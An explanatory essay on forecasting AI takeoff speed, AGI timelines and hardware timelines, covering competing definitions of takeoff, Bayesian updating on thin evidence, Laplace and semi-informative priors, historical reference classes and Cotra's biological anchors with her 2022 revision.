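# Updating forecasts of AI takeoff speed and hardware timelines on thin evidence

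## What is being forecast and why the evidence is thin

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that has a limited effect on the world to AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", accelerating progress in which each generation of AI helps build the next. Older texts often call this the singularity. For decades people mostly speculated about it, but research groups now publish probabilities that it will happen by particular dates and revise them every few months.

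People often confuse timelines, takeoff speed and hardware timelines. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. A hardware timeline is a forecast of when a given amount of computing power will be available at a given price.

A timeline is hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies the milestone. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones sound similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events whose dates people call "timelines", including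 the first system with some particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Even for a single milestone, a forecaster's range of plausible dates can be very wide. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all coding at a leading company by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085.

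Takeoff speed concerns what happens after the milestone that such a forecast predicts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deliberately stops at that milestone. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its model does not treat research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth running, as a separate skill, so it cannot forecast what happens after AI takes over research. Whether the milestone comes early or late, the takeoff that follows could be slow or very fast.

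Hardware progress is a third thing to forecast, though early forecasters nearly merged it with the first. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers, reasoning from the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. This turns a hardware timeline into an AI timeline by assuming that AI arrives when machines match the brain. Later forecasters count effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A hardware timeline covers only the physical part.

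### Measures of takeoff speed

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the period between a machine reaching human-level general intelligence and becoming radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, notes for a reading group on the book, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These classes are hard to apply because "moderate" covers anything from a couple of months to several years, and forecasters have no agreed test for when a machine has reached either level.

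Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff speed by economic output instead. Under his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reproduces the wording. Anyone with output statistics can check the result. But "slow" here means growth of about 19% a year. In an Overcoming Bias review of Bostrom's book, the economist Robin Hanson put the current doubling time of the world economy at fifteen years, or growth of under 5% a year.

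Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures takeoff by the tasks AI could automate rather than by economic output, because AI might improve explosively while bottlenecks kept its effect on the economy small or late. Takeoff runs from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. Being able to perform a task is not enough, because there must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who now does the work. Davidson conceded that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but 5% seemed too low because a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, could reach it, and at 50% AI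 might already be transforming the economy. The median estimate for the time from 20% to 100% was about three years. Davidson also pointed out that it is hard in practice to measure what share of tasks an AI can do.

The AI Futures Project forecasts capability milestones inside AI companies. The first is the Automated Coder (AC). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says a company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which adds research taste to coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind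 of intellectual work. Under the more exact definition in the group's 2025 model, a TED-AI given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in today's United States.

Takeoff speed is the time between any two of these points, or between one of them and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The group defines ASI as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years.

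A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. In January 2030, a laboratory's best model becomes an AC, and AI could by then readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. The laboratory uses the model for its own research. It has a SAR by June, a TED-AI and enough chips to automate the remaining 80% of tasks by December, and a superintelligence by the summer of 2031. Customers notice little because the laboratory sells only older, weaker models. World output grows by 5% in 2030 and by 20% a year from 2031 to 2034. It first doubles within a single year in 2036, when automated factories open in large numbers.

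| Measure | What happens in this history | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | About six months, from December 2030 to summer 2031 | Moderate |
| Christiano: does a four-year doubling come first? | Yes, output doubles over 2031–2034, before 2036 | Slow |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Eleven months | Fast, against a median of three years |
| AI Futures Project: AC to TED-AI | Eleven months | Fast |

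In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also say that this divergence can arise because capability advances rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it.

The opposite split is possible too. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but hardly affects the economy until it is close to transforming it. A reply to the post tests this with simple arithmetic. If people produce H each year and AI produces A, total output is H + A. If A grows by a factor g each year while H barely changes, output doubles within a year once H + gA = 2(H + A), or A = H/(g − 2). When AI output triples yearly, this happens only once AI produces as much as people do. By then, the rise in AI output from almost nothing has roughly doubled the total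 over four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

With g = 10, the same formula gives the opposite result. The one-year doubling now begins when AI produces an eighth as much as people. By then, total output has risen by perhaps a quarter in four years, including ordinary growth, so the takeoff counts as "fast" by Christiano's test, however smooth the engineering was. This calculation assumes that AI only adds to human output. If people and AI make each other more productive, as they will to some extent according to the reply, AI's effect on output appears earlier and the takeoff looks slower.

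The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff are misleading. Scott Alexander noted on the blog Astral Codex Ten that, at every date before the jump in a sudden takeoff, AI would be further along in a gradual one, because weak systems would already be speeding up research. A "slow takeoff" in this sense brings large changes sooner. Forecasts are less likely to be misread if they give the number of years between two named points instead of using either term.

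### Why the evidence is thin

Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so there is no record of how often takeoffs are fast. AI Impacts looked for the closest precedent in economic history, a doubling of world output that took less than a quarter as long as any earlier doubling. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records from that period are sparse. If these estimates are reliable, growth has sped up abruptly before, but two prehistoric episodes are very weak evidence about how quickly software will improve.

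Short trends fill part of the gap. The best known tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, and added that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports that only six data points drove the faster estimate. A four-month doubling time means eightfold growth a year, so those six points made a large difference to the forecast. They were probably worth fewer than six independent observations, because companies adopt one another's methods and a single change in training methods can raise several points at once.

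Forecasts extrapolated from so few data points depend heavily on assumptions. In the AI Futures Project's model, one setting governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and METR found that changing it could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Waiting for more data may not help much, because longer tasks cost more to build and to time with human workers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved.

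AI forecasters also get almost no feedback. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and Moravec replaced the 2010 date with 2040 eleven years before it could be tested. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a central weakness of the field, because without them nobody can check whether events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Some questions may never resolve. AC and SAR depend on what a company would prefer, and no company has to make that choice. The November 2026 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if one happens, their accuracy will stay unknown. Takeoff forecasts take the longest to check, because takeoff is measured from a milestone that timelines forecasts are still trying to date. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's co-author, wrote in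 December 2025 that little evidence on takeoff was likely to appear within a year, and that arguments over how to model it mattered more for the time being.

A few companies hold the evidence that could resolve the most uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues list internal productivity figures, logs of code changes and records of how research projects proceed. Outsiders rely largely on what researchers at those companies report about themselves, and those researchers have reasons to stress how much AI contributes. Giving outside evaluators access helps only partly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let evaluators see confidential evidence but redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore got the conclusions without most of the data. Publishing the redacted evidence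 would still have left uncertainty, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

### What makes a piece of evidence strong

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. In its odds form, for two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The left side gives the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the evidence. The first ratio on the right gives the prior odds, the odds before seeing it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is true.

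Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an Automated Coder arrives before some date, so the prior odds are 1:4. Then a result comes in that had a 60% chance of appearing if the Automated Coder arrives before that date and a 20% chance if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. The posterior odds are 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 imagined worlds, the Automated Coder arrives before the date in 20, and 12 of those produce the result. Of the other 80, 16 produce it. So the Automated Coder arrives before the date in 12 of the 28 worlds where the result appears.

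A second result of the same strength would raise the odds to 9:4, or 69%, if it were independent of the first. If it repeated the same facts in another chart, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the forecaster should stay at 43%.

The formula does not take into account how striking a result looks. An event with a 1% chance under both hypotheses will surprise everyone but should not change anyone's forecast. An unsurprising event with a 90% chance under one hypothesis and a 30% chance under the other is evidence as strong as the result in the example. Mowshowitz raised this with forecasters who had sharply changed their forecasts in response to METR's assessment, asking what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to contain.

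The steeper time-horizon trend after 2024 is thin evidence because it is likely under more than one hypothesis. One is that time horizons grow faster than exponentially and will soon rise sharply. Another is that companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and that this gave a temporary boost. If the chance of seeing a steeper trend was 80% under the first hypothesis and 70% under the second, the likelihood ratio is about 1.14, and a forecaster who gave the first a 20% probability would raise it to 22%.

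Kokotajlo weighed the same two explanations in the AI Futures Project's 2025 post and leaned towards the temporary boost, partly because progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, including some where there was no theoretical reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. The explanations differed more about future growth. If the boost was temporary, growth should fall back towards its long-run rate once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing power used in training. Otherwise, the growth rate should keep rising.

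## Choosing a starting probability

Bayes' rule needs a prior, and the obvious way to get one is to count how often the event has happened. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, has never been built, so this method would give it a probability of zero. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a less extreme rule. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far.

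Laplace's rule treats history as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance p of success. Before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A given p produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so by Bayes' rule the density of p after n failures is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The area under that curve is 1/(n + 1), which makes the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging (1 − p)^m over this density gives the chance that the next m trials fail too:

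(n + 1) ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(n+m) dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

P(success within m trials) = m/(n + m + 1)

AI research began as a field at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then is a trial, 70 have failed, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

A forecaster could also count each doubling of computing power as a trial. If there were, for illustration, 50 doublings in the past and 20 in the next ten years, the chance would be 20/71, or about 28%. This is more than double the chance from counting years, because the coming decade has one seventh as many years as the past but two fifths as many doublings. Dividing the same years into shorter trials has almost no effect. With 840 months in the past and 120 in the next ten years, the chance is 12.5%.

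The choice of trial brings a belief about hardware into the prior. Counting doublings assumes that each one is equally likely to produce AGI, whether it takes six months or three years, so the forecaster needs a hardware timeline to know how many are coming. If growth slowed enough that the next ten years brought only eight doublings, the chance of AGI in that period would be 8/59, or 14%, close to the answer from counting years.

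### Semi-informative priors

At the start of research, before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is far too optimistic. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to the 64 years up to 2020, got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 and rejected the figure. Correcting the initial optimism would also lower the later estimate.

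Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first trial, 1/N, by looking at comparable projects. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next m trials becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1)

which is Laplace's rule when N = 2. Davidson's central choice for yearly trials was N = 300, which gives 16/379, or 4.2%, by 2036. It implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years of research. If N is 100 the result is 8.9%, and if N is 1,000 it is 1.5%. No other input affects the answer as much.

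The evidence for N is weak, as Davidson admitted. The most relevant comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build. Davidson listed 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he conservatively estimated a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives 1/300. He got a second estimate of about 1/170 from famous mathematical conjectures, based on the rough chance that an open one is solved in any given year, though proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. To set an upper limit, Davidson considered the other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. If each had a first-year chance much above 1/100, the same method would predict implausibly many of them within a decade.

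Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the 2036 figure from 8.9% to 12% if N is 100, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% if N is 300. A more technical input, the number of "virtual successes", determines how quickly failures lower the initial estimate. Suppose the first-year chance is 1/100 and a century of research fails. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/200. With a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1,100, which Davidson thought an overreaction, and with ten, it falls only to 1/110.

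The last input is the definition of a trial, and here Davidson's results follow the same pattern as the two Laplace calculations:

| What counts as a trial | Central estimate for AGI by 2036 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1–10% |
| A 1% increase in all AI research done so far, in researcher-years | 8% | 2–15% |
| A 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run | 15% | 2–25% |

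Counting research gives a higher figure than counting years because the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with a typical 4.3% for all American research. Davidson's assumptions about computing power imply about 59 doublings between 1956 and 2020 and another 11 to 21 by 2036, depending on whether the largest training run costs $100 million or $100 billion by then. Half of the weight in the 15% estimate also went to late start dates. Davidson combined all three definitions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

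Decades of failure therefore lower the probability of AGI less than people tend to assume. If the first-year chance was 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. A forecaster who gets a figure well below 5% from this framework must have thought, before anyone had tried, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation ignores everything about AI systems except whether AGI exists. The formula gives a 10/379 chance of AGI by 2036, or 2.6%, when run again from the end of 2026 with N = 300. The estimate has fallen by more than a third over six years in which AI improved enormously. Davidson warned in 2021 that the framework's near-term figures were too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Ignoring what AI can do now probably makes them too low. That is tolerable in a prior, provided the forecaster then updates it with evidence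 about AI capabilities.

The report's academic reviewers mostly objected to how it expressed uncertainty. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought a draft's central figure of 7.3% was much too precise for such subjective inputs. They wanted a wider range, or perhaps no single probability. Joe Halpern, a computer scientist, called the report the most serious attempt of its kind but wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. He pointed out that a forecaster would give heads a 50% probability for both a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias, despite knowing much more about the first.

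Davidson showed in reply that this distinction can change decisions. Suppose that four of five equally credible models put AGI far away and the fifth puts it near. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far, while doing nothing is worth 1 either way. Averaging the models gives preparation an expected value of 3/5, so doing nothing is better. But someone who wants to minimise their worst-case regret should prepare, because preparing leaves them at most 1 worse off than the alternative, while doing nothing could leave them 2 worse off. Averaging is harmless for people who maximise expected value, but Halpern argues that not everyone should maximise it.

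Halpern also doubted that the chance of success stays constant, since a breakthrough, a war or a hostile government would change it. A commenter on the explainer *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the framework useless because AI research has no identifiable "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson answers this sort of criticism by saying that the trials are a convenience and that what matters is the resulting distribution over how much effort AGI will take. Models with several successive steps gave similar answers after about fifty years, so long as nobody assumed how many steps were left.

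Robin Hanson's objection is harder to answer. A simple curve can put the median date about right and still be badly wrong near its beginning. The year 2036 is near the beginning of the curve that starts in 1956, which doesn't reach 50% until 2255 with N = 300. The framework is therefore least reliable for early dates, the ones forecasters are most interested in.

### Reference classes for takeoff speed

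Forecasters base their prior for takeoff speed on reference classes, which are sets of past events that resemble a takeoff. They can't use Laplace's rule because there are no past takeoffs to count.

Of the reference classes, past changes in the growth rate of the world economy suggest the fastest takeoff. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits two million years of estimated world output with a few periods of steady exponential growth. In the version Hanson prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry, once industry fully dominates. Each period grew roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. If the next change is of similar size, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, growth picks up noticeably in 2041, and within six years the economy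 has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The data hardly constrain this forecast. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, whose average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the preferred version. It predicts a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. Two models that fit the past about equally well therefore allow doubling times from nine days to four years. When Hanson refitted both to data from before 1900, the simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000 and the preferred one 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold.

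Even the number of past accelerations depends on the model. Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. That amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which makes three accelerations in a period where Hanson's preferred model has one. Productivity leaves out growth in population and capital, so the two accounts don't directly contradict each other, but a forecaster could build quite different reference classes from them.

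Sudden jumps in particular technologies form a larger class. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially revised in 2020, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate happened at once. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 represents a hundred years of progress in five years, so it is a 95-year discontinuity. Discontinuities of at least a hundred years are "large", and those that clearly break with a well-established trend are "robust".

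Of 38 trends, 12 had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and ten events caused all of these discontinuities. Nuclear weapons, for instance, delivered about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. Chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a well-known neural network from 2012, didn't produce a jump that large in image recognition either, though only two earlier years of competition results were available for comparison.

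It is unclear which of these numbers should be the prior. About 32% of trends had a large, robust jump at some point, but such jumps occurred at an average rate of only 0.001 per trend per year, or about 1% per decade. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from 50 technologies instead and found 12 with big jumps. Its guess is that a closer look would confirm about four of these as large and robust, or about 8% of the 50, and it suggests that even this may be too high.

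The counting rule also fits AI badly. It measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI trends are fast, so a jump in AI must be very large to count. At METR's original estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about 150,000. To count as even a moderate discontinuity, AI would have to go in one jump from one-hour tasks to tasks that take 75 working years. AI could go from automating coding to superintelligence within months without any jump large enough to count in this study.

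Ordinary technological diffusion suggests the slowest takeoff. New inventions usually take decades to change much, because people have to buy them, learn to use them and reorganise work around them. Some of the cases AI Impacts examined fit this pattern. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. American syphilis deaths were never more than ten years ahead of their trend, even after penicillin. The 69-year gap in the survey of AI researchers may partly reflect the same expectation, since Sarma and colleagues say full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But they note that rewording a single milestone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, so the gap is a poor measure of how long deployment takes.

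People disagree about which reference class applies partly because they mean different things by "takeoff." The diffusion of earlier technologies is the natural comparison for changes in the wider economy, while jumps in technical performance are a closer comparison for progress inside a laboratory. The substantive disagreement is over whether AI will remain a tool that people use or will take over the work of inventing. In nearly all the technology and diffusion cases, people made and adopted the improvements at human speed. If AI does both, those cases may be poor guides, and changes in the growth rate of the whole economy look more relevant. If people still limit the pace, AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the printing press.

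A forecaster can accept Hanson's reference class without expecting a sudden breakthrough. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes Hanson as expecting a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, followed by doubling every few months or faster. According to notes by AI Impacts, Hanson also thinks AI is unlikely to be "lumpy", meaning no single advance is likely to account for much of the progress. Rapid growth would then come from many small innovations.

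Averaging over the reference classes seems like a fair compromise, and it is easy to test with an example. Suppose the probability that AI goes from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in under a year is 50% if past growth modes are the right comparison, 10% if technological discontinuities are, and 1% if ordinary diffusion is. These numbers are invented, but the spread is realistic.

| Weights on growth modes, discontinuities and diffusion | Chance of a takeoff in under a year |
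|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 33% |
| Equal | 20% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 9% |

Averaging the reference classes shifts the disagreement to how much weight each class should get. Equal weights don't settle it, because the average depends on how someone divides history into classes. Treating the farming and industrial revolutions as separate classes raises the equal-weight average to 28%, while separating hardware discontinuities from software ones lowers it to 18%. Davidson could adjust the weights on different priors for AGI because some made its absence by 2020 more surprising than others did. The weights for takeoff can't be adjusted this way, because all three classes are compatible with nothing having happened yet. Averaging does rule out extreme answers, since anyone who gives growth modes even a 10% weight can't go below 5%.

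### How much of the prior survives an update

The table below applies likelihood ratios of 2, 5 and 20 to four priors for AGI between 2027 and 2036. The first two priors use Davidson's formula with yearly trials, and the other two come from the Laplace calculations.

| Source of the prior | Prior | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly trials, N = 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
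| Yearly trials, N = 300 | 3% | 6% | 13% | 38% |
| Laplace, yearly trials | 12% | 21% | 41% | 73% |
| Laplace, doublings of computing power | 28% | 44% | 66% | 89% |

The choice between counting years and counting doublings changes a forecast more than a likelihood ratio of 2 does. Two forecasters who choose differently start with odds of AGI by 2036 that differ by a factor of nearly 40. Bayes' rule multiplies both odds by the same likelihood ratio, so that factor doesn't shrink when they update. Even after a ratio of 20, which would be remarkably strong evidence in this field, one forecaster thinks AGI by 2036 is unlikely and the other thinks it is nearly certain.

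Enough data can overcome a low prior. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) gave the additive model of productivity a low prior probability, and data from many countries and periods still favoured it over the exponential model. A forecaster who starts at 1% would need four independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, to reach even the 28% at which another forecaster starts.

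## Forecasting from the supply of computing power

A forecaster can apply Laplace's rule to doublings of computing power without knowing how many AGI will take. A more ambitious approach estimates how much computing power AGI would need and works out when somebody will have it. The argument has four premises:

1. Some amount of computation is enough for human-level AI.
2. Forecasters can put bounds on that amount.
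3. They can predict when a developer will be able to afford it.
4. Human-level AI will follow soon afterwards.

The brain supports the first premise because it is a physical system of limited size that produces human intelligence. Moravec also used the brain to support the second premise. Kurzweil reasoned similarly but expected the software to take about ten years longer than the hardware. Both compared the running speeds of brains and machines. Training a modern AI system takes far more computation than using it for any one task, so later forecasters asked how much computation it would take to train a human-level system.

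Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, made a simple estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain from birth to adulthood by multiplying published estimates of the brain's speed by eighteen years. The median speed, 10^18 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, gives a total of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Moravec's much lower estimate of the brain's speed gives about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the largest AI experiment of the time had already used nine times that much without getting close to human-level AI.

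Developers have now almost reached the median figure too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Grok 4 was not AGI. This doesn't refute the first premise, since Carey assumed a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's. But it counts against the fourth, at least for anyone who expects AI to arrive as soon as the hardware does. (If the algorithms come much later, developers will have computing power to spare, a hardware overhang, which affects takeoff speed.)

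### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave the most detailed version of the argument in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". The report forecasts transformative AI, which Cotra described in a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. Its model has three factors.

The first is the computation required to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra's main anchors assume a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and then estimate how much training it needs:

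training computation = computation per second of experience × effective horizon length × number of data points

The effective horizon length is how much experience a model needs to get feedback on its performance. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback after about a second, while one learning to master new skills might need hours. Lengthening the horizon from a second to an hour multiplies the total computation by 3,600. Other anchors include all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

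The second factor is algorithmic progress, which Cotra assumed would halve the required computation every two to three years. The third is how much computation a developer can buy, which depends on spending and chip prices. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. Spending on one training run could rise to about 1% of US GDP, which Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts at $233 billion for 2021. The result was a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

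A simplified calculation shows how sensitive such dates are. Let R be the computation required with 2020 methods, C the size of the largest training run in 2020, and g the yearly growth factor of effective compute. Then

years until affordable = log(R/C) / log g

Suppose R is 10^35 FLOP, C is 10^23 and g is 3.6. Closing the gap of twelve factors of ten takes 21.6 years, until about 2042. If R is ten times larger, the date is only 1.8 years later. A tenfold error shifts the date more once spending reaches its ceiling, because progress can then come only from cheaper chips and better algorithms. At Cotra's rates for those two, another factor of ten takes about four years.

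Errors in the growth rate g are worse because they compound. If g is 10.7 instead of 3.6, the same twelve factors of ten take 11.7 years, and the forecast date is about a decade earlier.

### Whether the brain constrains the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked the second premise in a fictional dialogue in 2021. He mainly objected that AI developers don't work the way evolution did, so the computation a brain uses is very weak evidence of how much an AI will need. That amount depends on the AI's algorithm, which nobody knows in advance. According to *Bio Anchors*, a 2022 review by Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky also thought unpredictable paradigm shifts were more realistic than gradual algorithmic progress. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because researchers who believed that current methods would take until the 2050s would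 look for better ones.

The objection has some force because the range of estimates is wide. Carey's estimates of the brain's speed run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP per second. In the example above, effective compute would take about 21 years to grow by the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report was meant to bound the date of AI's arrival, not pinpoint it. If brute-force training with known methods would work, the date when it becomes affordable is roughly the latest AI would arrive, and a better method could only make it arrive sooner. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky added that developers would probably reach even some of the report's more extreme milestones this century.

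This is a good defence of the modest claim "probably by 2100", but it gives much weaker support for a 15% chance by 2036, because knowing the latest date doesn't help much in estimating how soon a better method might appear. The bound was also uncertain, since Cotra gave only an 80% chance that scaling up the techniques of 2020 would work without an astronomical amount of computation.

In 2026, Alexander defended the anchors again, on different grounds, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He argued that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* replies that such averaging hides bad reasoning. Rough guesses can combine into a decent estimate when each is off by about a factor of two, since five of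 them would typically miss by a factor of 4.6 in total. But averaging can't fix a calculation whose inputs have no connection to the answer, and the critic says this is true of the evolutionary anchor because nematode worms account for over 90% of it.

The cancellation helps the median more than the rest of the distribution. An early date requires a low amount of computation, so its probability depends directly on the weight given to the low anchors, regardless of the high anchors' estimates. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast that Alexander considered current in 2026.

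The two sides also disagree about whether the paradigm has changed since. Alexander thinks it hasn't. The critic points to test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to work out an answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter objects that having a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, which would limit test-time compute to a one-time gain. Either way, AI improved in a way that the size of training runs doesn't measure.

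### Cotra's revision and the input that was wrong

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She calculated that this implied a likelihood ratio of (0.35/0.65) / (0.15/0.85), or about 3.

The most important reason was that Cotra now thought a less capable system would be enough. She had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science, but now required only that it automate most AI research. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI researchers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. A system that automates AI research might not need to learn new skills efficiently, so a short training horizon became more plausible, and Cotra gave explicit weight to the possibility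 that simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would work. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research than she had assumed in her trend lines.

Other reasons came from observation. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' predictions. Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting that in the simplified calculation brings the date forward by a little under two years if spending is still growing at that point, and by about four years if it has stopped growing.

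The ratio of 3 overstates how much new evidence arrived in those two years, because much of the ratio came from reconsidering old evidence and changing which system would count.

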